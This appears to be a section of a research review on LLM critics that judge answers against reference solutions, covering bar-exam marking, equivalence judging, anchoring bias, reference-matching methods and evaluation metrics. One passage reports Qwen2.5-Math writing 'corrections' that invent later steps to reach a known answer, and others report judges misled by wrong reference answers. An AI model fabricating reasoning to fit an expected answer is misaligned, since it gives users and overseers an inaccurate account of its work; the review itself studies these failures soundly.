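In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. All of them had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's marking regulation, which separates the conclusion from the reasoning and gives each combination a range of marks out of 10.

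| Reasoning | Conclusion matches the official answer | Conclusion doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no range |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no range |

Under the regulation, an answer with good reasoning and a wrong conclusion can score higher than one with unusable reasoning and a right conclusion. But graders judge how good the reasoning is, not whether it differs from the reasoning in the official answer.

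One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the Royal Gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The official answer is that the seller can demand payment from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects an outsider who deals with the company in good faith. One candidate reached the same conclusion, arguing that outsiders couldn't be presumed to know of an unpublished change and that buying refrigerators was within the company's purpose, but never named Section 1023/1.

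The three examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8, though all of them accepted its conclusion. The one who gave 1 called Section 1023/1 "the decisive provision" and allowed only minimal credit without it, while the one who gave 7 thought the provision was implicit. The regulation has no rule for this situation. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, respectively.

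The reply to the two questions would be "supports, differs", with a note that the answer doesn't name Section 1023/1. The raters could all agree with that. They disagreed about how much the omission should lower the mark, which whoever sets the exam has to decide, because a comparison with the official answer can't settle it. A prompt for marking law answers should therefore list the provisions that an answer must name and state whether applying a rule without citing it is enough.

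If the prompt leaves this open, critics will decide for themselves, and they tend to decide the same way. The examiners split similarly over two more answers to the same question. Across the three answers, the strict examiner's average mark was 1.3, and the other two averaged 6.7 and 7.2. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.3, came near the strict examiner, and it was strict about only two of the three answers. The models' agreement on lenient marks doesn't make leniency the correct reading of the regulation. Three answers to one question can't show how common such splits are, and on the other 12 answers the examiners agreed with each other nearly as well as the three leading models did.

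A single mark isn't enough because it can hide problems that the critic found in the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini's comments consistently described the reasoning in these three answers as wrong or incomplete, but it still marked them between 7.5 and 8, in the range for good reasoning, because the conclusions were correct.

Raters can also disagree about whether the conclusions match. On an answer about a partnership's debts, two examiners thought the conclusion didn't match the official one, but all three leading models thought it did.

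### Can models tell when two pieces of reasoning are the same?

The question about difference is only useful if critics can answer it. The closest evidence comes from biology. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied hypotheses that a system of language models had written to explain unexpected experimental findings. Each hypothesis was a chain of causes, from a first event through intermediate steps to the finding. The researchers edited the hypotheses in controlled ways and asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether each original and its edited version described the same mechanism.

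It judged every reworded pair to be the same, including pairs that used different names for the same biological entities. This is encouraging for the levels that a critic should ignore.

Replacing a step was harder to detect, and the result depended heavily on the prompt. When the edit replaced the first event in the chain, the judge caught 38% of the changes with a prompt that only asked "same or different". It caught 83% when the prompt included written criteria for what makes two mechanisms the same, and 96% when the prompt also had it compare the first event, the route and the outcome separately before giving an overall verdict. This somewhat supports asking about parts of an argument separately, although all the replies came from a single call.

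When the edit replaced a step in the middle, the judge labeled only 13% of pairs different with the written criteria and 21% with the separate comparisons. The judge wasn't necessarily wrong, since the criteria mention the "essential route" and one intermediate step may not be essential to a biological mechanism. But one false line in the middle of a worked solution is enough to invalidate the argument. If critics of math solutions behave the same way, a reply of "same" is much less trustworthy than it looks, and a critic could easily accept an answer like the one that doubles the bedrooms to get 24.

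Similarity measures that need less compute did worse. Comparing shared words detected none of the replaced first events, and comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, detected 8%. Most of the text in these pairs was the same, so replacing the first event barely changed the overall similarity score.

Byun and colleagues also swapped the order of the two hypotheses given to the judge. This changed 5.6% of its verdicts on the edited pairs, whereas repeating the question in the same order changed none. Difference is symmetrical, so if swapping two solutions changes the reply, one of the replies must be wrong and the case deserves a closer look. This check doesn't work for the question about the conclusion, because one text can support another without the reverse being true.

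Three judge models agreed with one another on 96–98% of 180 unedited pairs. But no biologists labelled those pairs, so the models could have made the same mistakes.

### Permission or a question

Published prompts usually permit alternative methods. Li and colleagues' prompt tells the critic to accept any reasonable solution and not to reject solutions "solely because they use equivalent expressions". ProofGrader's alternative-approach policy is more detailed.

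If a prompt only tells the critic that a solution may use a different method, the output doesn't show whether the critic noticed one. When one of Li and colleagues' critics labels a valid step a "calculation error", a reader can't tell from the label whether the unfamiliar method misled the critic. Asking separately whether the reasoning differs at least records the critic's answer. If the critic reports both a difference and an error, a person knows to check whether the "error" is only a difference in method.

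The prompt below is an illustration of how to ask both questions. It is untested.

> You will see a problem, a reference solution and an answer. Assume that the reference is correct.
>
> **A. Reasoning.** Does the answer's reasoning differ from the reference's? Ignore differences in wording, in the order of steps and in how much working is shown. Count it as different if the answer reaches its conclusion without the reference's main intermediate results, or bases a result on different facts. Reply "same", "differs" or "cannot tell". If it differs, copy the first line of the answer where it does. A different method can be correct, so do not say here whether the reasoning is right.
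>
> **B. Conclusion.** Look only at the answer's final conclusion. Does the reference support it, contradict it, or do neither? Reply "supports", "contradicts", "unrelated" or "cannot tell".
>
> **C. Reference.** If you think the reference may be wrong, say where, but do not change your replies to A and B.

For the answer that counts all the bedrooms and bathrooms, a good critic would reply "differs", copy out "3 × 12 = 36 bedrooms", and then reply "supports". For 12 + 3 = 15, it would reply "differs", copy out the whole answer, and again reply "supports".

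The second question uses the neutral word "differs" because "deviates from the reference" or "fails to follow the reference" would suggest a fault before the critic had looked for one. How much such wording matters is unknown, but Byun and colleagues found that changing the criteria alone can more than double how often a judge reports a difference.

The critic's reply is easier to check if it copies out a line from the answer. A program can confirm that the line occurs there, and a person can see what the critic is talking about. The Thai answer shows why this would help. In the published English translation, the candidate cites only Section 66, on a company's purpose. Yet GPT-5.4 Pro credited the answer with references to Sections 1022 and 1023, and the strict examiner also wrote that the candidate invoked Section 1023. They may have meant that the candidate applied those rules without citing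 them. The distinction matters here because the dispute is about whether the candidate should lose six or seven marks for a missing citation.

The first difference isn't always the first error, and there may be no error at all. In the answer that ends with 72 − 36 − 21 = 16, the first difference is the 36, which is correct, and the error is in the last line. Critics may also place the difference too late. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports that when a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to locate the error much later than it occurred.

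### One call or two

The critic can answer both questions in one reply or in two separate calls. In one reply, the text it generates first is in its context when it answers the other question, and could influence that answer.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier judgment affects a later one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt added a note that the text was a revision, an attempt number, and a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with these details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. A careful judge would have ignored the previous score because it was random. However, the revision note and attempt number may have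 caused part of the drop.

A second experiment used labels, which are closer to the verdicts here. GPT-4.1 sorted human-labeled commercial messages into three categories. Adding a wrong label from a supposed earlier evaluation reduced its accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had sorted correctly without the label, it moved 17 to the wrong category the label suggested.

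Warning the model to disregard the earlier evaluation worked on the messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. It didn't work when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, where the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. Telling the critic in the prompt to treat the two questions independently is therefore unreliable.

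These experiments don't quite match the situation here. Their earlier judgment was about the same question, seemed to come from somebody else, and was either random or wrong, whereas a critic's reply about the conclusion is about a different question, is its own, and is usually right. Yeadon and colleagues' physics critics were in a more similar situation when the prompt said a false answer was correct, and they often found an "error" in sound steps. A critic that has just written "contradicts" could well do the same when it reads the reasoning.

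Separate calls, as in SelfCheck, remove this risk, but the model then has to read the problem, the reference and the answer twice. For the call about reasoning, one could also delete the last line of both solutions so that the critic can't simply compare the final answers. That would help with long solutions, but it would delete all of a one-line solution such as 12 + 3 = 15.

If both questions have to go into one call, asking about the reasoning first seems safer, as in the specimen prompt. An earlier "differs" is unlikely to distort the critic's answer on whether 15 equals 15, because that question is narrow and has a definite answer. Comparing two arguments takes more judgment, which an earlier "supports" or "contradicts" could influence. However, a critic that has already settled the conclusion may find it easier to leave it out when comparing the reasoning, which would favor the opposite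 order. An experiment could easily show which order works better.

### Checking the answers that differ

When an answer differs from the reference, the critic should check whether each line follows from the problem and the earlier lines, not whether the reference contains it. In the valid alternative, 36 follows from 12 bedrooms in each of three cylinders, 21 follows in the same way, and subtracting both from 72 gives the number of kitchens. The line 12 + 3 = 15 fails this check because nothing explains why adding bedrooms to cylinders should give kitchens.

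Changing the numbers is another way to test the reasoning in problems like this one. With 75 rooms instead of 72, the reference's method gives 18 kitchens. The valid alternative also gives 18 (75 − 36 − 21), but 12 + 3 still gives 15. This test requires a method that can be rerun with new numbers, so it can't be used for most proofs or legal arguments.

Checking only the answers whose reasoning differs saves work, but how many errors it catches depends on how well the critic spots differences. In an invented example, the reference supports the conclusions of 1,000 answers. Of these, 800 use the reference's reasoning, and 8 of the 800 contain a hidden error. The other 200 use different reasoning, and 40 of them contain an error. If the critic sorts the answers perfectly, checking the 200 covers 40 of the 48 flawed ones. If it mistakes half of the 40 for "same", the check covers only 20, and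 the other 28 flawed answers pass with their steps unchecked. Byun and colleagues' results for middle steps make the second case plausible. Checking a random sample of the "same" answers as well would show how many errors were getting through.

The check can also be wrong, because critics without a reference tend to be lenient. A prompt can give the critic the reference for its facts and still ask about each line separately, but the critic may then go back to comparing methods.

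*CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a collection of 1,135 problems from Iran's informatics olympiad, was built with a similar two-stage process. The researchers wanted to find mistakes in the problems and their official solutions. One critic looked for typing errors and unclear wording, another checked the logic, and a third checked whether the final answer matched. Each ran three times, and a majority vote combined the results. The researchers sent every case with even a minor flag to a second stage because the first stage raised many false alarms. Some of these came from critics misreading very brief official solutions. For possible errors in the original source, the second stage therefore expanded the short solution before judging it again. The critics didn't check whether one method differed from another, but the false alarms over brief solutions suggest that step size can mislead a critic even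 when it isn't supposed to matter.

### Comparing models by their replies

People often use critics to rank several models, and it is tempting to turn the six combinations into points for this purpose. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, give a reason not to. They worked out when an imperfect judge will still put models in the right order. Suppose that a judge can only pass or fail an answer. It passes good answers with probability a and bad ones with probability b, and a share p of a model's answers are good. The share of answers that pass is then

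a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (a − b)·p

If a is greater than b, the pass rate rises with p, so a better model gets a higher pass rate even if a and b are unknown. With three or more levels of marks, this is no longer guaranteed, because the same marks can be consistent with opposite rankings.

Even for pass and fail, the guarantee requires a and b to be the same for every model, and conformity bias breaks this condition. Suppose a critic passes 95% of good answers that use the reference's method, 70% of good answers that use another method, and 10% of bad answers. Model X gives good answers 80% of the time, always by the reference's method, and passes 78% of the time. Model Y gives good answers 85% of the time, half of them by other methods, but passes only about 72% of the time, so the critic ranks it below X even though it is the better model.

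If the critic is asked about the reasoning in every answer, its replies show that model Y's reasoning differs from the reference far more often than model X's. The critic may still have judged Y's answers fairly, since the unusual ones might really have been worse. But the replies identify which answers a person should grade before trusting the ranking.

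## Adapting the reference to the answer's own method

Another way to prevent false alarms is to keep asking the critic where the first error is, but give it a reference that follows the answer's own method. Any difference between the answer and the reference should then be an error. Li and colleagues found that critics judged alternative solutions far better with such a reference, but the references they used were near-copies of the solutions under review. In practice, somebody has to find or write a reference that uses the same method as the answer.

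### Correcting the student's own solution

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar had a model write a reference that matches the student's attempt. The model sees the problem, the dataset's solution and the attempt, and rewrites the attempt, changing "only the portions that are incorrect and need edits". In the space station problem, the student correctly finds 5 kitchens in each cylinder but gives 5 as the total. The corrected version repeats the student's first five steps and changes the sixth to 3 × 5 = 15, so the first line that differs shows where the mistake is. Ask-Before-Detection also generates a reference to fit the answer, but its model has to solve the problem without help.

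They tested six models on two sets of flawed solutions whose first wrong step was already known. The sets were 1,002 attempts at school problems from GSM8K, with about 6 steps each, and 2,077 solutions to competition problems from PRM800K, with about 13 steps each. Each model had to give the number of the first wrong step with no reference, with the dataset's solution, and with a corrected attempt it had written itself. Picking a step at random would be right 18.3% of the time on the school problems and 9.5% on the competition problems.

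| Critic | School, no reference | School, dataset's solution | School, corrected attempt | Competition, no reference | Competition, dataset's solution | Competition, corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
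| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The dataset's solution helped every model except Qwen on the school problems, and all six on the competition problems. Replacing it with a corrected attempt helped four models further. On the school problems, the extra gain was 11.8 points for Llama 3 70B but only 2.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 1.0 for GPT-4o. On the competition problems, these three gained 5.7 to 8.9 points. LearnLM, which Google tuned for teaching, hardly changed. Even at their best, the models missed about a third of the errors in the school problems and half of those in the competition problems.

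The comparison probably overstates the benefit of using corrected attempts as references. The prompts told the critic to reply with only a step number, so a critic given the dataset's solution couldn't write out any reasoning. A model that first wrote a correction had already gone through the attempt with a correct solution in view, which is most of the reasoning needed to find the error. Letting the critic reason at similar length with the dataset's solution would show how much of the gain comes from matching the student's method. If the model changed only what was wrong, a program could find the error by looking for the first changed line, without a critic.

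Every attempt in both sets contains an error, so the study doesn't measure false alarms on correct answers. Given a correct answer, the model should return it unchanged, and the critic would then compare the answer with itself. The verdict would therefore depend entirely on the rewriting. "Correcting" a valid but unfamiliar line would lead the critic to a false alarm. If the model missed a hidden error, such as counting the sister's apples, the critic would probably miss it too.

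### When the correction keeps the mistake

Qwen2.5-Math was the only model that did much worse with a corrected attempt as the reference than with the dataset's solution. On the school problems it was barely better than random, although it could solve 83% of them.

In one of these problems, James turned 27 three years ago, and in 5 years Matt will be twice James's age. James will then be 35 and Matt 70, so Matt is 65 now. The student calls Matt's current age x, but in step 5 doubles the wrong person's age, writing 2(x + 5) = 35, and gets 12.5.

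The correct equation is x + 5 = 2 × 35. Qwen's corrected version has x + 5 = 35/2, which is the student's wrong equation rearranged. In step 6 it multiplies both sides by 2 but writes 2x + 10 = 70 instead of 2x + 10 = 35, which gives x = 30. It then adds 5 to get 35, subtracts 5 again, and claims the result is 65. A critic comparing the two versions would find equivalent equations in step 5 and the first real difference in step 6, one step too late. Qwen solved the same problem correctly when it saw only the question.

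Srivatsa and colleagues suggest that Qwen invents these later steps to reach the known answer. This correction still passes their check that corrected attempts end with the right answer. They also read 15 corrections from each model. At least 93% were correct for each of the other five models, compared with 70% for Qwen. Only 63% of Qwen's followed the student's approach. The sample is small, but the difference is large and fits Qwen's poor results.

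Asking for a smaller correction gives the model less room to distort the student's steps to fit the answer. The prompt in *InT* (2026) has a model check an attempt against a reference solution, stop at the first critical error, and write a single step to insert before it, from the student's perspective. The model doesn't rewrite the later steps, so it can't distort them. However, one step doesn't show whether the rest of the student's method would work.

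The danger is greater if the reference also repeats the answer's wrong conclusion, which could easily happen when a model writes the reference without a trusted solution. Yeadon and colleagues' experiment with false answers gives an idea of the effect. When the prompt gave a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, critics flagged the solution 39 points less often than when they had no reference answer. In the 177 cases where a critic had located the first error exactly without a reference answer, critics passed the solution 98 times when given the wrong answer and twice when given the true one.

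Stronger critics also missed more flawed solutions when the reference answer was wrong in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the flawed solutions without a reference answer and 27% with the matching wrong one. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the share fell from 83% to 19%. These prompts contained only a final answer, and a full solution with the same mistake might mislead critics even more.

### How much alignment explains

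To find out why corrected attempts helped, Srivatsa and colleagues measured how well each reference covered the student's text before the first error, using a score that compares words by meaning. On the school problems, the dataset's solutions scored 89.5 out of 100 and the corrected attempts scored 95 to 96. They also trained a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, to predict whether a critic would locate the error. The coverage score was the strongest predictor, accounting for 17.9% of the total importance. The position of the error accounted for 13.1%, and whether the critic could solve the problem accounted for only about 1%.

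This supports matching the reference to the answer, but less firmly than the ranking suggests. The importance measure tends to favour features with many possible values, such as a coverage score, over yes-or-no features, such as whether the critic solved the problem. A separate test found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating its error, so that result is more secure.

Qwen's corrections to the school problems had a coverage score of 95.0, about the same as the other models', yet its accuracy was close to random. The coverage score measures only how well a reference follows the student's solution up to the error, but a useful reference must also differ from the solution at the error.

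### Choosing among several references

Olympiad problems often have many published solutions, so a grader may be able to pick a suitable one instead of writing it. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, in *RefGrader*, collected solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade proofs in five steps:

1. **Clustering.** The model lists the two to five main ideas of each forum solution in order, groups solutions with the same list, and keeps one from each group.
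2. **Matching.** It lists the main ideas of the proof under review and picks the reference that shares the most ideas with it in order, counting from the start.
3. **Analysis.** It breaks that reference into main steps and smaller ones.
4. **Marking scheme.** It divides 7 points among the main steps.
5. **Grading.** It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and applies the marking scheme.

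Treating a contradiction as an error is sound even if the proof uses another method, because two correct solutions can't contradict each other.

They tested this on 90 Gemini proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and on a selection of proofs that 12 models wrote for two 2025 olympiads. The table shows how far, on average, the marks were from human marks on a scale of 0 to 7.

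| Version | 2025 olympiads | Shortlisted problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matched reference only | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Matched reference and marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Same, with more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Same, with points for intermediate results reached | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The matched reference alone made little difference to the size of the errors, but it helped the model rank the proofs. The correlation with human marks rose from 0.66 to 0.71 on the 2025 proofs and from 0.60 to 0.70 on the shortlisted problems. Most of the improvement came with the marking scheme. Without a reference, the model almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that had made no progress. Its mark was within one point of the human mark for 32% of the 2025 proofs, compared with 61% to 67% for the versions with marking schemes. Giving every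 proof the most common mark would have been within one point for 56%.

These results don't show whether matching the reference to the proof's method matters, because no version used a reference with a different method. One could test this by giving every proof the same official solution and keeping the other steps unchanged.

Matching also depends on what the forum contains. The model must name one of the available references, with no option to answer "none of these". If a proof shares no main ideas with any of them, the tie-breaking rule selects the first on the list. The grading prompt allows alternative methods, but an incomplete alternative step gets no credit, "even if the core insight is correct". An unfinished proof by an unusual method could therefore score lower than an equally unfinished one by a familiar method.

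### Matching the reference step by step

A critic can also keep a single reference and match parts of it to each step of the answer. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), the critic goes through the answer once. For each step, it names the related steps in the reference, the relevant sentences in the problem and any other steps of the answer it needs. It then explains whether the step is correct and labels it.

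This helps when the reference and the answer divide the work differently. If Jake has 10 candies, gives away 4 and buys 6, the reference may calculate 10 − 4 = 6 and then 6 + 6 = 12, while the answer calculates 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 in one line. The critic can match that line to both lines of the reference. About a fifth of the steps in the tests needed this kind of matching.

Rizvi and colleagues used SPARE to have Llama 3 8B label the steps of 86 solutions that people had also labelled. The model's labels matched the human labels on 87.5% of steps for GSM8K and 76.2% for MATH. They compared SPARE with judging each step by how often a model's continuations from it reach the right final answer. The two methods were about equally accurate, but SPARE used less than half as many tokens and made different mistakes.

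| Steps in the answer | Correct steps rejected, SPARE | Correct steps rejected, continuations | Wrong steps accepted, SPARE | Wrong steps accepted, continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple match | 16% | 33% | 30% | 15% |
| Match with several steps | 19% | 49% | 33% | 13% |

SPARE therefore raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Qwen2.5 3B, a small model trained on SPARE's labels, showed the same tendency more strongly. On a separate test with MATH problems, it recognized 89% of the fully correct solutions but located the first error in only 16% of the flawed ones. A larger Qwen model, trained on six times as many human-labelled examples, scored 90% and 48%.

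Rizvi and colleagues write that their method doesn't penalize valid alternative solutions, but the prompt in the extended version of *SPARE* tells the critic to label a step incorrect if it "doesn't match" the reference. The list of error types is more lenient, because "no step match" applies only to a step that also can't be inferred from the problem. The line 3 × 12 = 36 bedrooms has no counterpart in the space station reference but does follow from the problem, so the critic could label it correct or incorrect. The reported test results don't separate out alternative methods.

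Matching can also hide an error. In one problem, two of four friends cook and the other two clean. The reference solution multiplies four choices for the first cook by three for the second, then divides by 2 because the order doesn't matter, giving 6. A flawed solution has "four choices for who cooks" and three for who cleans. The critic called this a complete match because both solutions mention four choices, but in the reference those choices are for the first cook only.

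### Learning from references, then working without them

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, use references only to train the critic. Their method, SCRIT, starts with 452,000 problems and solutions to them from seven models. It keeps problems with at least one right and one wrong final answer. The critic, Qwen2.5 72B, receives a solution to review and another solution with the right final answer as its reference, then writes four things:

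1. an analysis of the reference, covering its main concepts, crucial steps and likely pitfalls
2. a critique of each step of the solution under review, stopping at the first error
3. a conclusion about whether the solution is correct and, if not, where it first goes wrong
4. a correction that follows the solution's own approach up to the error and then finishes it properly

The reference doesn't have to use the same method as the solution under review, on the reasoning that different solutions to a problem share the same underlying concepts. SCRIT picks the reference at random from the solutions with the right final answer. Half of the solutions under review also have the right answer, so the critic practises approving solutions that differ from its reference.

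The same model then checks each correction without the reference and discards the critique if it finds an error. This check is meant to remove critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference's. About 51% of critiques passed, ranging from 92% for GSM8K problems to 27% for olympiad problems. Tang and colleagues trained the model on 170,000 of these critiques, without showing it the references.

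| Test, without a reference | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Correcting a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| Correcting its own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Locating the first error (combined score) | 37.8 | 45.0 |

The reference contributed to this. When the model trained on critiques written without one, its score for locating errors levelled off at about 38.7. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong critic at the time, scored 58.9. The gain on the model's own solutions was small, which fits the wider evidence that models have difficulty checking their own work.

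A model generated the answers used to decide which solutions in the training data were correct, and when people checked 100 problems, about 85% of those answers were right. Even a solution with the right answer can contain a false step, so some references were probably faulty.

The filter's other weakness is that it checks only the correction. Suppose the critic flags a valid step in a correct solution and replaces it with another valid step. The correction is sound, so the critique passes and may teach the model to raise false alarms. The correction tests would miss this too, because the final answer would still be right. The error-location score penalizes false alarms, but it combines them with missed errors.

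### Compared with asking a second question

Asking whether the reasoning differs takes little extra text, even if the critic answers in a separate call. A corrected attempt requires the model to write a whole solution before the critic begins. RefGrader can reuse its clusters, analyses and marking schemes for every proof of the same problem, so each new proof needs only the matching and grading calls. SCRIT moves the extra computation to training. It required generating critiques of 665,000 solutions and training for several hours on 32 large GPUs. That makes little sense for marking one class's homework but could be worthwhile for a service that checks millions of answers.

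The easiest alternative is to keep the reference as it is and limit what the critic may flag. The prompt in *Cliff* (2026) tells the critic that a solution with the right final answer is almost always correct, that it must never flag a step for being unnecessary or informal, and that it should accept a step when unsure. These rules would help keep the critic from flagging the valid space station answer, 72 − 36 − 21 = 15, but they could also keep it from flagging the invalid one, 12 + 3 = 15.

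Overall accuracy may not reveal this problem. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a program comparing only final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on their physics solutions, higher than the 0.796 their critics averaged when given the true answer. But the program would miss all 24 solutions that had a right answer and a false step.

Some answers can't be given a useful matching reference. The answer 12 + 3 = 15 has no sound method to preserve, so a correction would have to replace the whole line. An original proof may have a sound method, but a forum may have nothing like it, and a model can adapt the official solution only if it understands the new method. A model that has trouble following the proof as a critic will probably also have trouble rewriting the reference to fit it. Asking about the reasoning doesn't solve this either, but a person can use a reply of "differs"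 to choose which answers to read.

The two approaches could also be combined. The critic could first compare the answer with the original reference, and a model could write a corrected version only if the reasoning differs. With the original reference still available, the critic might also detect a correction like Qwen's, which reaches Matt's correct age of 65 but omits that he will be 70 in five years. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

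## How such prompts are tested

To test a critic, researchers give it answers that people have already labelled and compare its replies with the labels. A useful test counts false alarms and missed errors separately, because a critic that rejects unusual methods can have the same overall accuracy as one that overlooks errors. It also checks whether the critic identifies the real error when it flags an answer, and whether its replies stay the same across reruns and rewordings of the prompt.

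### An invented example

Suppose experts have judged 300 answers. They found 100 valid answers that use the reference's method, 100 valid answers that use another method, and 100 flawed answers. A critic then checks all 300 against the reference, with these invented results:

| Answers | Critic accepts | Critic flags |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, reference's method | 95 | 5 |
| Valid, another method | 70 | 30 |
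| Flawed | 15 | 85 |

The critic is right about 95 + 70 + 85 = 250 of the 300 answers, so its accuracy is 83%. This figure doesn't show the 25-point gap between the two kinds of valid answer. If only 10 of the 200 valid answers used another method, the same critic's accuracy would rise to about 91% and the gap would be even harder to notice, so alternatives need their own test set.

Several standard measures summarize such a table. Here, "positive" means that the critic flags the answer.

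- The true positive rate is the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, which is 85%. The other 15% are missed errors.
- The false positive rate is the share of valid answers that the critic flags, or the rate of false alarms. It is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%, but this combines 5% for the reference's method with 30% for other methods.
- Precision is the share of the critic's flags that are right. The critic flags 85 flawed answers and 35 valid ones, so its precision is 85 out of 120, or 71%.
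- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. Here it is 2 × 0.71 × 0.85 ÷ (0.71 + 0.85), or about 0.77.

Published F1 scores don't all use this definition. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on valid answers, which would give this critic 0.84. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) treats "correct" as the positive verdict, which would give it 0.87. The choice matters most for a lenient critic. A critic that accepted all 300 answers would score 0 by the *ProcessBench* definition and 0.80 by the *FindTheFlaws* one.

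Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of answers on which the critic and the experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. The experts call 2/3 of the 300 answers valid, and the critic accepts 180, or 0.6. By chance, both would say "valid" for 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 of the answers and "flawed" for 0.333 × 0.4 = 0.13. So pₑ is 0.53, and κ is (0.83 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.64. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

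Kappa also works with more than two verdicts, such as "supports", "contradicts" and "unrelated". It can also measure agreement between two people or between two runs of the same critic. But the 25-point gap shows up only in separate false alarm rates for the two kinds of valid answer, not in kappa or F1.

### Naming the real error

A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The space station answer ends with the false subtraction 72 − 36 − 21 = 16, but a critic might identify the valid 36 as the error instead. A test that checks only verdicts would count that reply as a success.

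*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks critics to judge 2,999 solutions to school problems and, for each solution they reject, to give the first wrong step and explain the mistake. Each of these three tasks is scored. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B rejected 83.0% of the wrong solutions. It identified the first wrong step in only 38.9% of all the wrong solutions, and both the step and the reason in only 32.7%. In more than half of the solutions it correctly rejected, it blamed the wrong step.

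FindTheFlaws covers more difficult material. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long answers that experts had checked:

- Adversarial MedQA has model-written answers to medical exam questions.
- GPQA Diamond Plus has graduate-level science questions with correct solutions and flawed ones written by experts.
- Modified TheoremQA has correct and flawed solutions to problems that apply theorems.
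- Python650 has arguments for and against proposed computer programs.
- CELS has sentence-by-sentence labels for answers about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language.

In the match task, a model classifies an answer as correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, it describes the error in a flawed answer, and a Claude model judges whether that description agrees with the expert's. The table gives the best model's score on each task and a comparison score for naming the error.

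| Dataset | Match (F1) | Naming the error | Comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4%, one clinician |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | 69.1% | 78.5%, o3 with the correct solution |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | 87.4% | 90.5%, o3 with the correct solution |
| Python650, arguments about programs | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6%, human experts |
| Python650, right verdict for wrong reasons | not reported | 40.1% | 26.4%, human experts |

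The two scores for a dataset are on different scales, so the difference between them means little. On GPQA, a model that called every answer correct would have an F1 of 0.667, so 0.799 is less impressive than it looks. Comparing models gives better evidence that the tasks require different skills. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at separating correct GPQA answers from flawed ones, but it was worse at naming the errors.

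In the GPQA row, OpenAI's o3 named 69.1% of the errors unaided and 78.5% with the correct solution beside the flawed one. Recchia and colleagues conclude that models miss some errors that they can find when they have the correct information. That is plausible, but when o3 had the correct solution, it also had labels showing which solution was flawed. Without the correct solution, it had to decide whether there was an error at all. This difference could explain part of the gain, and the 95% intervals overlap (62.4–75.8% and 72.7–84.4%).

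The last row of the table is closest to the case of "supports" with bad reasoning. Each argument in that row reaches the right conclusion about whether a program works, but for the wrong reasons. The best model named the flaw in 40.1% of them. After reading some of the failures, Recchia and colleagues suggest that models find flaws more easily in arguments that also reach a wrong conclusion.

The human experts scored even lower, at 26.4%. An argument can have several faults, and two experts may describe different ones, so a low score doesn't always mean that the critic missed the problem. A test of right answers with bad reasoning should list every acceptable description of the error or compare the critic's answer with several experts' descriptions.

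### What three larger collections label

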